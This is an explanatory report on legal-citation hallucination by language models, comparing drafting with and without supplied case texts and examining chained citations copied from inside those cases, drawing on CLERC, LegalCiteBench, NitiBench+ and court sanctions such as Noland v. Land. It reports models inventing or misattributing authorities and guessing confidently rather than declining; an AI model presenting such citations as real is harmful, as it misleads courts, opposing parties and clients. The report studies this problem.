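# Does giving a language model the source cases prevent fabricated legal citations, or lead it to copy the citations inside them?

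## Legal citations and the ways a model can get them wrong

A legal citation is a short reference, in a standard format, to an authority, which is a case, statute or other source that a writer relies on to support a legal statement. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can draft court papers with citations, but some of the cases they cite do not exist. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, identified over 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number was growing each year.

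An obvious remedy is to put the text of the relevant cases in the model's prompt, so that it has real authorities to cite. These are supplied cases, and the citations inside them are inner citations. *CLERC* (Hou, Weller and colleagues, 2024), which tried this remedy, used 1.84 million US federal case documents with an average of 11.54 citations each. At that rate, ten complete opinions would contain about 115 citations to other authorities. A chained citation is an inner citation that the model copies into its draft without having been given the text of the cited work.

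### The parts of a citation

Here is a full citation to a case that Romig's *Indigo Book* (2022), a free manual of US citation format, uses in one of its examples:

*United States v. Finley*, 477 F.3d 250, 260 (5th Cir. 2007)

The case name comes first, followed by the volume number, 477, and the reporter, "F.3d". A reporter is a series of volumes that prints court decisions, in this case the Federal Reporter, third series. The decision begins on page 250. The second page number, 260, is the pincite, the page that contains the supporting passage. The parentheses contain the court, a federal appeals court known as the Fifth Circuit, and the year.

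Volume, reporter and first page are normally enough to find the decision, so the case name is partly redundant. That redundancy gives a cheap check. Liu and colleagues describe a model's citation to "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)". It looks perfectly normal, but 995 F.2d 348 is the address of a different case, *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

These details matter to courts because, in a common law system, they decide cases partly by following earlier ones, a principle called stare decisis. How much an earlier decision counts depends on which court made it. In the federal hierarchy described by Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) in *Large Legal Fictions*, Supreme Court opinions bind all lower courts, each Court of Appeals sets the law for the courts in its region, and District Court opinions bind no other court. The reporter usually indicates the court's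 level. Only Supreme Court cases appear in the *U.S. Reports*, but 13 Courts of Appeals share the *Federal Reporter* and 94 District Courts share the *Federal Supplement*, so the *Finley* citation, to the *Federal Reporter*, has to name its court.

Legal citations let a judge find each authority in a brief and weigh it without taking the lawyer's word for it. When an authority does not exist, the judge still has to search for it. In *Noland v. Land* (2025), the California Court of Appeal fined a lawyer $10,000 after spending what it called excessive time searching for authorities that did not exist. It also quoted *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case about precedents invented by a chatbot, in which the court had called reliance on fake opinions "an abuse of the adversary system".

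Lawyers also use signals to show how a cited authority relates to the sentence it supports or contradicts. Under the *Indigo Book*'s rules, a citation with no signal means that the source makes the same assertion as the sentence. "*See*" means that the reader must make an inference, "*cf.*" that the support is only by analogy, and "*but see*" that the authority clearly opposes the proposition. A model that copied a case name correctly but dropped a "*but see*" would present contrary authority as support.

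Liu and colleagues sort the errors they found in filings into five types: a citation that matches no case, a case name that does not match the reporter reference, a wrong pincite, a quotation that does not appear in the case, and a real case that does not support the point. In this report, "fabricated citation" refers to the first two types. The last type is misattribution, which means citing a real authority for something it does not say. An invented quotation is usually misattribution too.

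The briefs in *Noland* had both kinds of error. *Goldstine v. Liberty Mut. Ins. Co.* appeared to be invented. *Heckert v. MacDonald* is real, but the brief said it condemned "frivolous litigation tactics", and neither "frivolous" nor "tactics" appears in the opinion. In the opening brief, 21 of the 23 case quotations were false, though most of the cases they were attributed to exist. A database lookup would expose *Goldstine* but not the false account of *Heckert*. The opposing side seems to have learned of the problem only when the court raised it.

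### Closed-book answers, context windows and retrieval

A model answers closed-book when it is given no documents and relies only on what it learned in training. Dahl and colleagues explain that the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) based on the text so far, picks one, and continues. This process does not include looking up a case. The format of a citation is highly predictable, since it is usually a case name, a number, a reporter and another number. But the model can predict the particular numbers only if the case appeared often enough in its training data, and Dahl and colleagues found that models perform better on more prominent cases. This helps explain why wrong citations tend to be correctly formatted.

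The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, including the prompt and any supplied documents, so it limits how much case law one can supply. *CLERC* (Hou and colleagues) notes that by 2024 developers were reporting windows of up to a million tokens. The federal documents in the CLERC dataset average 2,279 words, so a window of that size would hold a few hundred of them. Many systems still supply excerpts. *Gaps or Hallucinations?* (Hou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual compromise of picking the most salient passage from each case, and warns that this selection can introduce its own errors. An excerpt may also keep a citation but omit the sentence that explains why the court cited that case.

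Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, automates the supply. A search step finds documents and places them in the prompt before the model writes. In the notation of *Gaps or Hallucinations?*, the model drafts paragraph *t* of a legal document by sampling

p̂ₜ ~ P(· | p₁, …, pₜ₋₁, R)

where p₁ to pₜ₋₁ are the paragraphs already written and R is the set of retrieved texts. Closed-book drafting is the same expression without R. The formula makes it fairly easy to see why one might expect both a benefit and a cost. Conditioning on R makes the names and numbers of the supplied cases much more probable, which is the point of the exercise. But the inner citations are in R as well. Unless the prompt or the training teaches the model to treat them differently, they too are correctly formatted, topically relevant strings, ready for copying.

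### Origin and correctness

One can sort the citations in a finished draft by where they came from.

| Origin | How to recognise it | Was the decision's own text in the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| A supplied case | The case is on the list of documents given to the model | Yes, whole or in part |
| An inner citation | The reference appears inside a supplied document, but the case is not on the list | No |
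| The model's memory | The reference is nowhere in the prompt, but the case is real | No |
| Nowhere | The reference is not in the prompt and matches no real case | No |

Some citations are hard to sort in practice. The model may have merely repeated a citation from the lawyer's own earlier paragraphs. It may also have memorized a landmark decision that a supplied opinion cites, and the draft alone does not show which source it used. "Matches no real case" means only that a search found none, and free databases have gaps. A mismatched citation like the *Grand Jury Subpoenas* example combines a reporter reference to a real decision with a name that does not belong to it.

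Citations with the same origin can be apt, misattributed or fabricated. One inner citation in the *Indigo Book*'s examples comes from *Georgia v. Public.Resource.org*, 140 S. Ct. 1498 (2020), where the Supreme Court held that nobody can own the copyright in annotations that legislators publish alongside a statute. The opinion quoted *Banks v. Manchester*, 128 U.S. 244 (1888), about the work of judges. Suppose a model receives the 2020 opinion but not *Banks*, and cites *Banks* anyway. If the draft cites it for the point that headnotes prepared by judges fall within their work as judges, the chained citation is real and apt. If the draft cites it for the rule about legislators' annotations, the citation is real but misattributed, because that rule came 132 years later. If the model gives *Banks* the 2020 opinion's volume, reporter and page, writing "*Banks v. Manchester*, 140 S. Ct. 1498",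 the citation is fabricated.

A chained citation can also be fabricated without any error by the model, because the supplied document already contained the fabrication. A system that received the opening brief in *Noland* as background reading and copied its citation to *Goldstine* would be reproducing its source exactly. Dahl and colleagues anticipate the general problem by distinguishing a response's consistency with the prompt from its consistency with the facts. They point out that when the prompt contains something false, a response that repeats it is consistent with the prompt but not with the facts.

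### Following citations from case to case

Drafters can sometimes properly take a citation from inside another case. Lawyers do this constantly, and law schools teach it. *Legal Research Tips for Your Summer Work*, from Fordham's Maloney Library, describes the One Good Case Method, in which the researcher reads a case, confirms that it is relevant, and uses it to find others. The researcher reviews the decisions that the court relied on to find older precedents, and uses a citator, a tool that lists later documents citing a given case, to find newer ones. The editors' headnotes, which summarise each legal point, help the researcher find cases on the same principle. The University of San Diego's *Summer Clerks Research Guide* likewise tells law clerks to use the citations in motions and briefs as "research shortcuts".

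In this method, the researcher treats the copied reference as a lead and then opens the decision. Widener University's *Legal Methods* guide adds a step, which is to run every cited case through a citator before filing, since a later court may have overturned it. The mistake is to cite a decision that nobody has opened. Under the rule in *Noland*, no court paper should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified", whether it came from AI "or any other source". A lawyer who copies a string of cases from an opponent's brief without reading them breaks the same rule. A model works faster, and the opened and unopened cases look exactly alike in its draft.

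Careful writers have a way of making them look different. When a passage in one case quotes another, the *Indigo Book* has the writer cite the case that the words came from directly and add a parenthetical that names the earlier one. For the example above, in the short form that writers use once they have cited a case in full (with "at" before the pincite), this gives:

*Public.Resource.org*, 140 S. Ct. at 1509 (quoting *Banks*, 128 U.S. at 253)

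"Citing" replaces "quoting" when the later court relied on the earlier case without quoting it. Either way, the reader can see that the citation to *Banks* came from *Public.Resource.org*, so it would be accurate from a model that had only the 2020 opinion. A bare citation to *Banks* from that model would be misleading, because it implies that the writer has read the case. The parenthetical is still no substitute for reading *Banks*, since the *Noland* rule, as worded, has no exception for citations disclosed this way.

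The *Indigo Book* also allows writers to omit an inner citation and mark the omission with "(citation omitted)", which doesn't identify the source removed. A newer and more contested form, "(cleaned up)", covers omitted citations, brackets and nested quotation marks. Justice Thomas used it in a 2021 Supreme Court opinion when quoting a sentence from an earlier case, *Semtek*. His quotation no longer showed that *Semtek* had credited a passage to a legal treatise, the Restatement of Judgments. When a model works from supplied text, these practices leave fewer inner citations for it to copy, but it may also credit words to the wrong court or book because its prompt doesn't show where they came from.

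### Two claims to test

The first claim is that a model invents fewer citations when its prompt includes the relevant cases. Researchers can test this by giving the model the same drafting task with and without the cases and looking up every citation. The second claim is that supplying cases introduces chained citations, which the model copies from inside those cases. In one sense this is trivial, because a model with no supplied documents has no inner citations to copy. The open questions are how often this happens and how often the copied citation is misattributed or fabricated. Answering them takes more work than testing the first claim, because someone has to trace each citation to its place in the supplied text and then open the decision it names.

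Both claims could be true, and *CLERC* reported evidence for each. The evidence is hard to interpret because researchers often use "hallucination" to mean different things. *Gaps or Hallucinations?* is more careful than most, and argues that a model's paragraph can differ from the judge's without being wrong. But its category of "citation hallucination" includes citations to nonexistent cases, citations that were not supposed to appear, and omissions of citations that were. Under that definition, an appropriate chained citation to *Banks* could fall into the same category as *Goldstine*.

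## Citing from memory: how often models invent authorities when given no sources

Judging whether supplying cases prevents fabricated citations requires knowing how often models fabricate them without those cases. That rate varies greatly between models and also seems to differ between case law and statutes. The most direct evidence on US court papers comes from a drafting experiment that Liu and colleagues ran alongside their count of court filings.

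### Eight generations of ChatGPT

Liu and colleagues collected real filings that contained AI fabrications and worked backwards to prompts that could have produced them. One of the 92 prompts asks for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation against waiving a plaintiff's court fees. The prompt describes her irregular income, debts and lack of savings, and tells the model to cite relevant cases but supplies none.

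Eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, answered the same prompts. Each was the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025, so people without a lawyer were most likely to use these models. Together they produced over 8,000 case citations, or about eleven per draft if each model answered each prompt once.

| Model | Fabricated citations | Chance of at least one among ten citations |
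|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% | 94% |
| GPT-4o, best release of mid-2024 | 1.23% | 12% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 49% |

The last column is a rough calculation, 1 − (1 − r)¹⁰ for a fabrication rate r, that assumes fabrications are independent. In practice they probably cluster in certain drafts, which would leave more drafts without any. Even so, a rate that sounds tolerable per citation can put at least one fabrication in a large share of briefs. The increase from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

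Newer models cite more obscure cases, but that can't fully explain why GPT-5.1 fabricates more. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmarks, with a median of over 500 later citations, while for GPT-4o the median fell as low as 105. Yet GPT-4o, which cited the most obscure cases, had the lowest fabrication rate. The experiment doesn't isolate another cause. Newer models also put more citations into each document, so there are more to check even when the rate stays the same.

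It is unclear how far the 6.57% rate generalises. The prompts come from filings in which AI had already made errors, so they may be harder than ordinary drafting tasks. The models were also not the strongest of their time. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson conclude only that the rates for free and low-cost models are probably not improving.

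### What a lookup catches

Liu and colleagues checked every citation against CourtListener, a free collection of court opinions, and Westlaw, a subscription research service. They counted only nonexistent cases and mismatched names, the two errors a lookup can find without anyone reading the opinion.

Misattributions pass the test, so the figures are a lower bound on how many citations would fail a careful check. Misattributions are common in court matters involving AI hallucinations. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 such matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. Misattribution occurred in 933 of the 2,203.

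Rates are much higher on some tests that also count unsupported content. *HalluHard* (2026) is a deliberately difficult benchmark of 950 multi-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and coding. It counts a claim as hallucinated if the reference fails or if the source does not contain what the model attributed to it. By that standard, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and over 30% with it. These figures are averages across the four fields, so they don't give a rate for law.

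A lookup can also wrongly flag a real case as invented because the database lacks it. Liu and colleagues encountered this problem while assembling briefs for LePhantomCite, their separate benchmark for citation checking. Lawyers had filed all of these briefs before 2022, yet CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of the 27,949 distinct citations. Checking CourtListener alone would have put the fabrication rate in these human-written briefs at about 10%. Most of the unmatched citations used numbering specific to Westlaw or its competitor Lexis, so searching Westlaw as well should remove many false alarms.

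*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) reports that the same AI-generated text had a hallucination rate of 15–21% when checked against one snapshot of a national legal registry, and 0.1–1.1% when checked against a snapshot built ten weeks later. The ranking of the four systems also changed. A reported fabrication rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which database the researchers used and how complete it was.

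*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) repeats the best-known older figures, the hallucination rates of 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Llama 2 that Dahl and colleagues found. Those rates come from questions about federal court cases, and they count a wrong statement about a real case as a hallucination. They don't measure how often models invent citations in drafts, so comparing them with 6.57% would greatly exaggerate the improvement.

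### Recovering the citations in a real opinion

Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, tested whether models can name the cases that a particular court relied on. They built 23,646 test items from 1,000 recent US opinions and tested 21 models on them. In the retrieval task, the model reads a short question written in a lawyer's voice and lists relevant authorities. In one question, the lawyer's client was a passenger in a car that New Jersey police searched without a warrant. The answer key is the list of citations in the opinion behind the question. For this question, it includes 392 U.S. 1, the stop-and-frisk case *Terry v. Ohio*.

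The score, called F1, combines citation precision (the share of the model's citations that are on the court's list) with citation recall (the share of the court's list that the model produced). If the model gives *n* citations, the court gave *g*, and *m* of them match, then

F1 = 2*m* / (*n* + *g*)

and Chen and colleagues scale the result to 100. Suppose the court cited 13 cases and the model names five, one of which matches. The score is 2/18, or about 11. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 6.80, so on lists of that size it would find fewer than one match per question. No model reached 7.

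This does not mean that 93% of the citations were fabricated, because a real and relevant case counts as a miss if the court did not cite it, and in most areas of law a lawyer could choose among many such cases. The matching rule compares reporter references, which causes further misses. One answer key lists *Rodriguez v. United States* as 135 S. Ct. 1609. A model that cited the case to another reporter, as 575 U.S. 348, would get no credit unless the key also listed that reference. A cap of about 400 tokens per answer also makes it hard to recover a long list of citations.

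Chen and colleagues had reviewers classify a sample of the unmatched citations as nonexistent, wrongly cited, real but irrelevant, or real and possibly relevant. They don't report the share in each class, so we don't know how many of the unmatched citations were fabricated.

The same problem affects the benchmark's most striking number, the Misleading Answer Rate. This is the share of low-scoring answers that name at least one specific authority:

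MAR = (answers scoring 40 or less that name an authority) / (all answers scoring 40 or less)

The rate of "misleading" answers exceeded 94% for 20 of the 21 models and was lowest, at 89.24%, for GPT-5-mini. In the example with 13 cited cases, a model that named five would need four matches to score above 40, so an answer naming five real and useful cases would count as "misleading" if the court had cited only three of them. The rate shows that these models seldom decline to answer when they fail to match the court's list, but it doesn't measure how often they invent cases.

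Another version of the task comes closer to supplying sources by listing two to four of the court's citations, without their texts, and asking for the rest. The best score was 6.35, no better than the 6.80 without the list. Some weaker models improved, perhaps because the listed citations show which state's reporters to use. Qwen3-14B, for example, rose from 2.54 to 6.34. But without the case texts, models had no further citations to copy. If the prompt had included the court's opinion, every expected answer would have been a citation inside it, and a model could have scored close to 100 by copying citations to cases it knew nothing about.

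Chen and colleagues' scores are weaker evidence than they first appear for their conclusion that models verify citations better than they generate them. In the error-detection task, the model reads a paragraph with one citation and must determine whether the citation's volume, reporter and page are right. A model that always reports an error but never supplies the right correction gets two points out of five, or 40 on the 100-point scale. Sixteen of the 21 models scored between 41 and 48. SaulLM-54B, a model trained on legal text, scored 75.59 on error detection but only 3.77 on retrieval.

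### Guessing and declining to answer

Chen and colleagues tested whether a simple instruction could reduce fabrication by telling three small open models not to guess if they were uncertain of the exact citation. The Misleading Answer Rate fell from 100% to 62.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 89.8% to 69.9% for Qwen3-14B, but only from 100% to 98.3% for Mistral-7B. Correct citations stayed near zero for all three. The instruction made some models decline to answer more often, which is useful in a court filing, but it could not give them references they had not learned.

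Newer models still do this, at least the cheaper ones. Demir tested six generative models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on excerpts from court opinions that cite a case and describe its holding in parentheses. The test hides the description and offers five candidate holdings plus "none of these". In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir had replaced the true holding with a similar one from another case, so "none" was correct. The models still picked a holding in many of those items, from 38% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 86% for GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the six.

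All the options are real holdings, so a wrong pick is closer to misattribution than to fabrication. A cautious model can also reject correct holdings. Jev, which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, picked a wrong holding in only 30.1% of the items without a correct one, but it rejected the correct holding in 26.2% of the items that had one, while every generative model did so in fewer than 8%.

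### Late-2026 models on Thai statutes

The clearest fabrication rates for late-2026 models are for citations of Thai statutes rather than US cases. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) turned decisions of three Thai courts into questions that ask for a verdict, reasons and the applicable statute sections. They tested 33 models on 500 of these questions from memory, with a search tool, and with a prompt that included the text of the sections the court applied. They checked the sections each model cited against a collection of 106,041 statute sections, excluding citations that the collection could neither confirm nor rule out.

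When citing from memory, the best models almost never invented a section. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections, and all of them exist. Gemini 4 Argon invented one of its 3,692 citations, and Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of its 4,940. At the other extreme, the open model Nemotron 3 Nano Omni invented 53.0% of its citations. Of the 19,815 invented citations across all models, 16,209 named a law that does not exist, and the rest named a real law with a section it does not have.

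These results show that models citing from memory do not inevitably fabricate, but they do not transfer directly to case law. Sections of a code are mostly numbered in sequence, so a model that knows the code's name and guesses a number will often hit a real section, though possibly the wrong one. In a guessed US case citation, the name, volume, reporter and page must all match the same case. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) found a similar gap in exam essays, where its annotator marked 66.9% of mentions of precedents as hallucinated, against 14.8% for statutes. The count of hallucinations includes quotations that contradict the source.

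A model can also cite a real section that is the wrong one. Most of the proprietary models in *NitiBench+* had an F1 between 0.26 and 0.60 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when their citations from memory were compared with the sections the court relied on. Part of the shortfall comes from citing extra sections that may be relevant, but a model that invents almost no sections does not necessarily cite the right ones.

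### The same questions with statute text available

Akarajaradwong and colleagues put the same questions to the same models with and without a search tool, which tests fairly directly whether access to legal text reduces fabrication. *CLERC* (Hou, Weller and colleagues) makes a similar comparison for US cases, including a condition in which models draft without any case text.

| Model | Invented sections, from memory | Invented sections, with search tool | Searches per question |
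|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.6 |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal | 11.1% | 0.0% | 16.1 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 14.9% | 1.1% | 10.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 37.6% | 0.7% | 5.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 44.3% | 0.5% | 2.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 53.0% | 6.7% | 2.9 |
| OpenThaiGPT 8B | 23.8% | 23.8% | 0 |

OpenThaiGPT, in the bottom row, is an accidental control because it had the search tool but never called it, and its rate did not change. The rate dropped by a very large amount for the models that searched. The answer format probably explains part of the drop, since a model with retrieved text copies an identifier printed beside each section, while a model working from memory has to produce the law and section number itself. A drafting system supplied with cases would work in roughly the same way as the models with retrieved text, so the drop is relevant here even if it is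 weak evidence of what the models know.

With the court's sections in the prompt, the proprietary models reached an F1 of 0.86 to 0.92, compared with 0.46 to 0.66 with the search tool. They mostly cited the sections they were given. The Japanese bar exam study had a similar result, since every model it tested hallucinated less when the prompt included the text of the law.

Neither result shows much about chained citations. Statutes also contain inner citations; for instance, section 116 of the Thai Bankruptcy Act refers to section 115. If a model received section 116 and also cited section 115, F1 would count section 115 as an extra section if the court had not relied on it, but would not show that the reference came from the supplied text.

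*NitiBench+* shows how supplied text can lead to a wrong answer under a correct citation. In a 2014 case, a woman claimed her late sister's old-age payment from the Social Security Fund. The court refused because section 77 quater of the Social Security Act did not list siblings as heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. A model agreed with the court when given the 2014 text but awarded the woman the money when given today's text.

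Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured this effect across 13 open models by replacing the text in force at the time of the decision with the current text. On the 428 questions where an amendment had changed the relevant rule, answer scores fell by 0.45 points on the Thai bar examiners' 10-point scale. Citation F1 fell by only 0.04, because the models kept citing the same section numbers.

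## The CLERC experiment: drafting with and without the cited cases

The drafting experiment in *CLERC* is the closest match to the Thai comparison for US case law. Hou and colleagues had four 2024 models continue real court opinions, with and without passages from the cases that the judge cited next. *Lawyer LLaMA* (2023) had already used the same general design to test a Chinese legal model with and without statute text.

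In the CLERC experiment, GPT-4o scored much better when its prompt included passages from the cited cases. Its citation recall rose from 3.28% to 89.87%, and its false positive rate fell from 71.49% to 6.41%. However, the false positives include real cases, so the rate does not measure fabrication alone. The two prompts also differed in other ways, so the passages may not explain all of the improvement.

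### Writing a judge's next paragraph

Each test item is a federal opinion cut off just before one of its paragraphs. The model reads the opinion up to that point and writes the next paragraph, which Hou and colleagues compare with the judge's own.

CLERC uses case citations as a rough sign that a paragraph contains legal analysis rather than facts or procedural history. Because federal opinions tend to cite more cases towards the end, it samples from the last third of each opinion, leaving out the final two paragraphs and any paragraph with fewer than two case citations. The test set has about 1,000 items.

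In one condition, the prompt also contains a passage from each case that the missing paragraph cites. RankLLaMA, a model that ranks texts by relevance, picks the passage. Each passage is labeled with the case's reporter reference, such as "440 U.S. 48". The other condition leaves out the passages and labels, but it isn't quite closed-book because the judge's earlier paragraphs are still in the prompt and contain citations that the model can copy.

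One item, printed in full in Hou and colleagues' *Gaps or Hallucinations?*, comes from a bankruptcy in Puerto Rico. A buyer had paid $3,000 for an option on a plot of land. The seller couldn't get the permits to sell it and later filed for bankruptcy, still owing the money. The court had to decide whether the seller also owed interest. In the missing paragraph, the judge only lists a treatise and three cases: *Butner v. United States*, *In re MacDonald* and *In re Milford Common J.V. Trust*.

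Both prompts set a length of 100 to 400 words, which is much longer than the judge's list. To reach that length, a model has to write something about each case, and it could misattribute any statement it adds.

### How CLERC scores the citations

Suppose the model's paragraph contains *M* case citations and the judge's paragraph cites a set of cases *C*. A hit is a citation in the model's paragraph to a case in *C*. Then

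recall = hits / |*C*|

precision = hits / *M*

false positive rate = 1 − (citations that are hits or appear in the earlier text) / *M*

In the Puerto Rico item, the model cited all three cases and no others, so its recall and precision are both 100% and its false positive rate is zero. If it had also cited *In re Prichard Plaza Associates*, 84 B.R. 289, that would be a chained citation to a real decision, since two of the three supplied passages cite it. Precision would fall to 3/4 and the false positive rate would rise to 1/4, the same as if the model had added an invented case.

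The measure can also miss chained citations. If the judge had cited *Prichard Plaza* earlier in the opinion, the model could have copied it from a supplied passage without adding to the false positive rate.

### Results for the four models

The table gives each score as a percentage, first without the passages and then with them.

| Model | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
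| GPT-4o | 3.28 → 89.87 | 7.66 → 52.84 | 71.49 → 6.41 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.07 → 62.64 | 0.84 → 33.41 | 7.17 → 4.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.32 → 42.67 | 0.70 → 32.65 | 25.28 → 5.27 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 0.00 → 37.22 | 0.00 → 36.59 | 84.62 → 4.34 |

All four models improved on all three measures. The near-zero recall without passages is weak evidence of fabrication, as are the low scores in *LegalCiteBench*. But it suggests that the models had not simply memorised these opinions, which are public and may have been in their training data.

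Llama-3's false positive rate was already low without the passages and hardly changed with them. But its precision without them was only 0.84%, so it rarely found the right cases either. If 0.84% of its citations were correct and 7.17% were false positives, the remaining 92% must have repeated cases that the judge had already cited in the earlier text.

It also seems to have cited very little. Hou and colleagues don't report how many citations each model produced, but one can estimate this by treating the scores as totals over the whole test set. Dividing recall by precision cancels the hits:

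recall / precision = (hits / |*C*|) / (hits / *M*) = *M* / |*C*|

This gives the number of citations the model produced per expected citation, and multiplying it by the false positive rate gives the number of false positives per expected citation.

| Model | Citations per 100 expected | False positives per 100 expected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43 → 170 | 31 → 11 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 → 187 | 0.6 → 9 |
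| Mistral-7B | 46 → 131 | 12 → 7 |

These estimates are crude, and they would be different if the published scores are averages over items. The estimates exclude Gemma because it had no hits without passages. They suggest that GPT-4o's false positives fell by about two thirds, less than the nine tenths that the rates imply, because it cited far more cases once it had the passages. Llama-3 probably produced more false positives with the passages than without, even though its rate fell. A lawyer who has to check every citation in a draft will care about the number of false positives as well as the rate.

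Small counts may also explain Gemma's rate of 84.62% without passages, the highest in the experiment. Eleven false positives among thirteen citations would give that figure.

The averages that Hou and colleagues printed in 2024 do not match their results for the individual models. The printed average false positive rate without passages is 40.64%, but the four models' rates average 47.14%. The printed average recall with passages is 54.88%, but the models' figures average 58.10%. The printed improvement in recall, 6,471%, doesn't quite follow from the printed averages either. The individual models' results are therefore safer to quote, though the direction is the same with both sets of figures. The relative fall in the false positive rate is 87% using the printed averages and 89% using the individual results.

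The paper's claim that GPT-4o "hallucinates the most" deserves more caution. Hou and colleagues repeat it in the abstract of the conference version, published in April 2025. It refers to GPT-4o's false positive rate of 6.41% with passages, against 4.34% to 5.27% for the other models. The gap is about two percentage points at most, and the measure counts real cases as hallucinations. GPT-4o also found by far the largest share of the expected cases.

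### What else differed between the prompts

The prompt with passages includes the instruction that the model "must explicitly use the reference cases and mention their reference ids", followed by a list of those ids. The other prompt has neither. A model given the first prompt could therefore ignore every passage, copy each id once, and get perfect recall and precision with no false positives.

*CLERC* includes no prompt with the labels and the instruction but without the passages, so we can't tell how much of GPT-4o's 89.87% came from reading the passages and how much from copying the list. Even copying the list was not automatic. The smaller models, Gemma and Mistral, had the same instruction and still missed more than half of the expected citations.

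Some evidence suggests that the models used more of the passages than the citation labels. Hou and colleagues also scored each paragraph with ROUGE, which measures how many words it shares with the judge's paragraph. GPT-4o's single-word score rose from 19.87 to 26.82 with the passages. But matching citations also raise the score, so ROUGE doesn't separate copying citations from using the rest of the passages either.

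The experiment also assumes perfect retrieval, because the supplied cases are the ones the judge cited, and real search is much worse. In the retrieval half of *CLERC*, each query was a passage from an opinion with one citation removed, and the search method had to find the missing case among 1.84 million documents. The standard keyword method, BM25, ranked the right case in its top ten for 11.7% of queries and in its top thousand for 48.3%. The best model, which Hou and colleagues trained on CLERC data, reached 23.2% and 68.5%.

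Keyword search can fail by favoring cases that repeat a name in the query. For one query about an inadequate answer to written questions from a company called Elk Run, the top result was an opinion that contained "Elk Run" 45 times. A RAG system in practical use would often supply cases like that one. Telling the model to use every supplied case would then push it to cite real but irrelevant authorities.

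### Passages instead of whole opinions

The printed examples of supplied passages are about 200 words long, roughly a tenth of an average CLERC document. A short passage contains fewer citations than the whole opinion, so the models probably had less opportunity to copy them than if they had been given full opinions.

A passage can also lack the point the judge cited the case for. In the Puerto Rico item, the passage from *Butner* is about mortgage law in North Carolina and other states. Courts usually cite *Butner* for the rule that state law generally determines property rights in a bankrupt's estate. The passage does not state that rule, yet the model's paragraph includes it and credits it to *Butner* at page 55.

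The other two passages contain everything the model needed. The one from *MacDonald* cites "*Butner v. United States*, 440 U.S. 48, 55" for the rule, and the one from *Milford Common* quotes the rule in almost the words the model used. *Butner* is a prominent case, so the model may have drawn on its training. But if it relied on the prompt, it took the holding from inner citations rather than from the *Butner* passage. CLERC counts the citation as an ordinary success for a supplied case.

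The prompt did contain part of *Butner*, so this is not strictly a chained citation, but it carries much the same risk. The model would be relying on another court's account of *Butner*, and anyone who checked the draft against the supplied passage would find no support for it.

### How far the results support the two claims

CLERC's false positive rate can't show whether supplying cases reduces fabrication, because Hou and colleagues did not check which of the false positives exist. Most of GPT-4o's were probably real. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the best mid-2024 release of GPT-4o fabricated only 1.23% of its citations when drafting without sources. The tasks differ, and the model versions may too, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain the gap between 1.23% and GPT-4o's 71.49% false positive rate without the supplied cases. The fall to 6.41% with them therefore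 probably reflects mainly GPT-4o switching from cases it chose itself to the cases on the list.

The false positive rate is more useful for the second claim, that models copy inner citations, because it sets an upper limit. A chained citation always counts as a false positive if the case was neither on the list nor in the earlier text. With passages provided, such citations therefore made up at most 6.41% of GPT-4o's output and at most 4.34% to 5.27% of the other three models' output.

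Hou and colleagues suggest that inner citations may be a source of the false positives and give an example in which GPT-4o cites *Haines v. Kerner*, which was cited inside a supplied passage. They don't report how many arose this way. The limit also comes from a setting that discouraged copying, with short passages and an explicit instruction to use the listed cases. It could be considerably higher for a system that supplies whole opinions and lets the model choose what to cite.

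Anyone can rerun the experiment, because Hou and colleagues have put the training and test files for the drafting task on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing datasets and models. A more informative version would compare four prompts:

- the earlier text alone
- the earlier text with the labels and the instruction
- the same prompt with the passages added
- the same prompt with the whole opinions in place of the passages

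The researchers would then look up every false positive in a case database and search the prompt for it. This would show whether each one was a fabrication, a chained citation or a real case recalled from the model's memory. Length should not be much of an obstacle, since a handful of whole opinions would take up only a small part of a million-token context window.

### Perfect scores for bad citations

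CLERC matches citations by their reporter reference, so a citation can count as correct even if everything else about it is wrong. In one example, Llama-3 wrote "P51 F.3d 1449, 1459", with a stray letter and no case name, and Hou and colleagues treat this as a correct citation to *Kayes v. Pacific Lumber Co.* The judge had cited *Kayes* to show that corporate officers can be liable as fiduciaries, people with a legal duty to act in another's interest. Llama-3 attached it to a definition of a fiduciary that the opinion had already given. Hou and colleagues use the example to warn that their citation scores overstate the quality of the writing.

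Two examples in the appendix to *Gaps or Hallucinations?* are worse. In the first, a defendant had died during a lawsuit, and the court was deciding whether a notice from his lawyer had started the plaintiffs' 90-day deadline for naming a replacement. The judge cited two earlier cases, 379 F.2d 94 and 359 F.2d 292, to support applying the deadline flexibly. The model cited both, so CLERC's formulas would give it 100% recall, 100% precision and no false positives.

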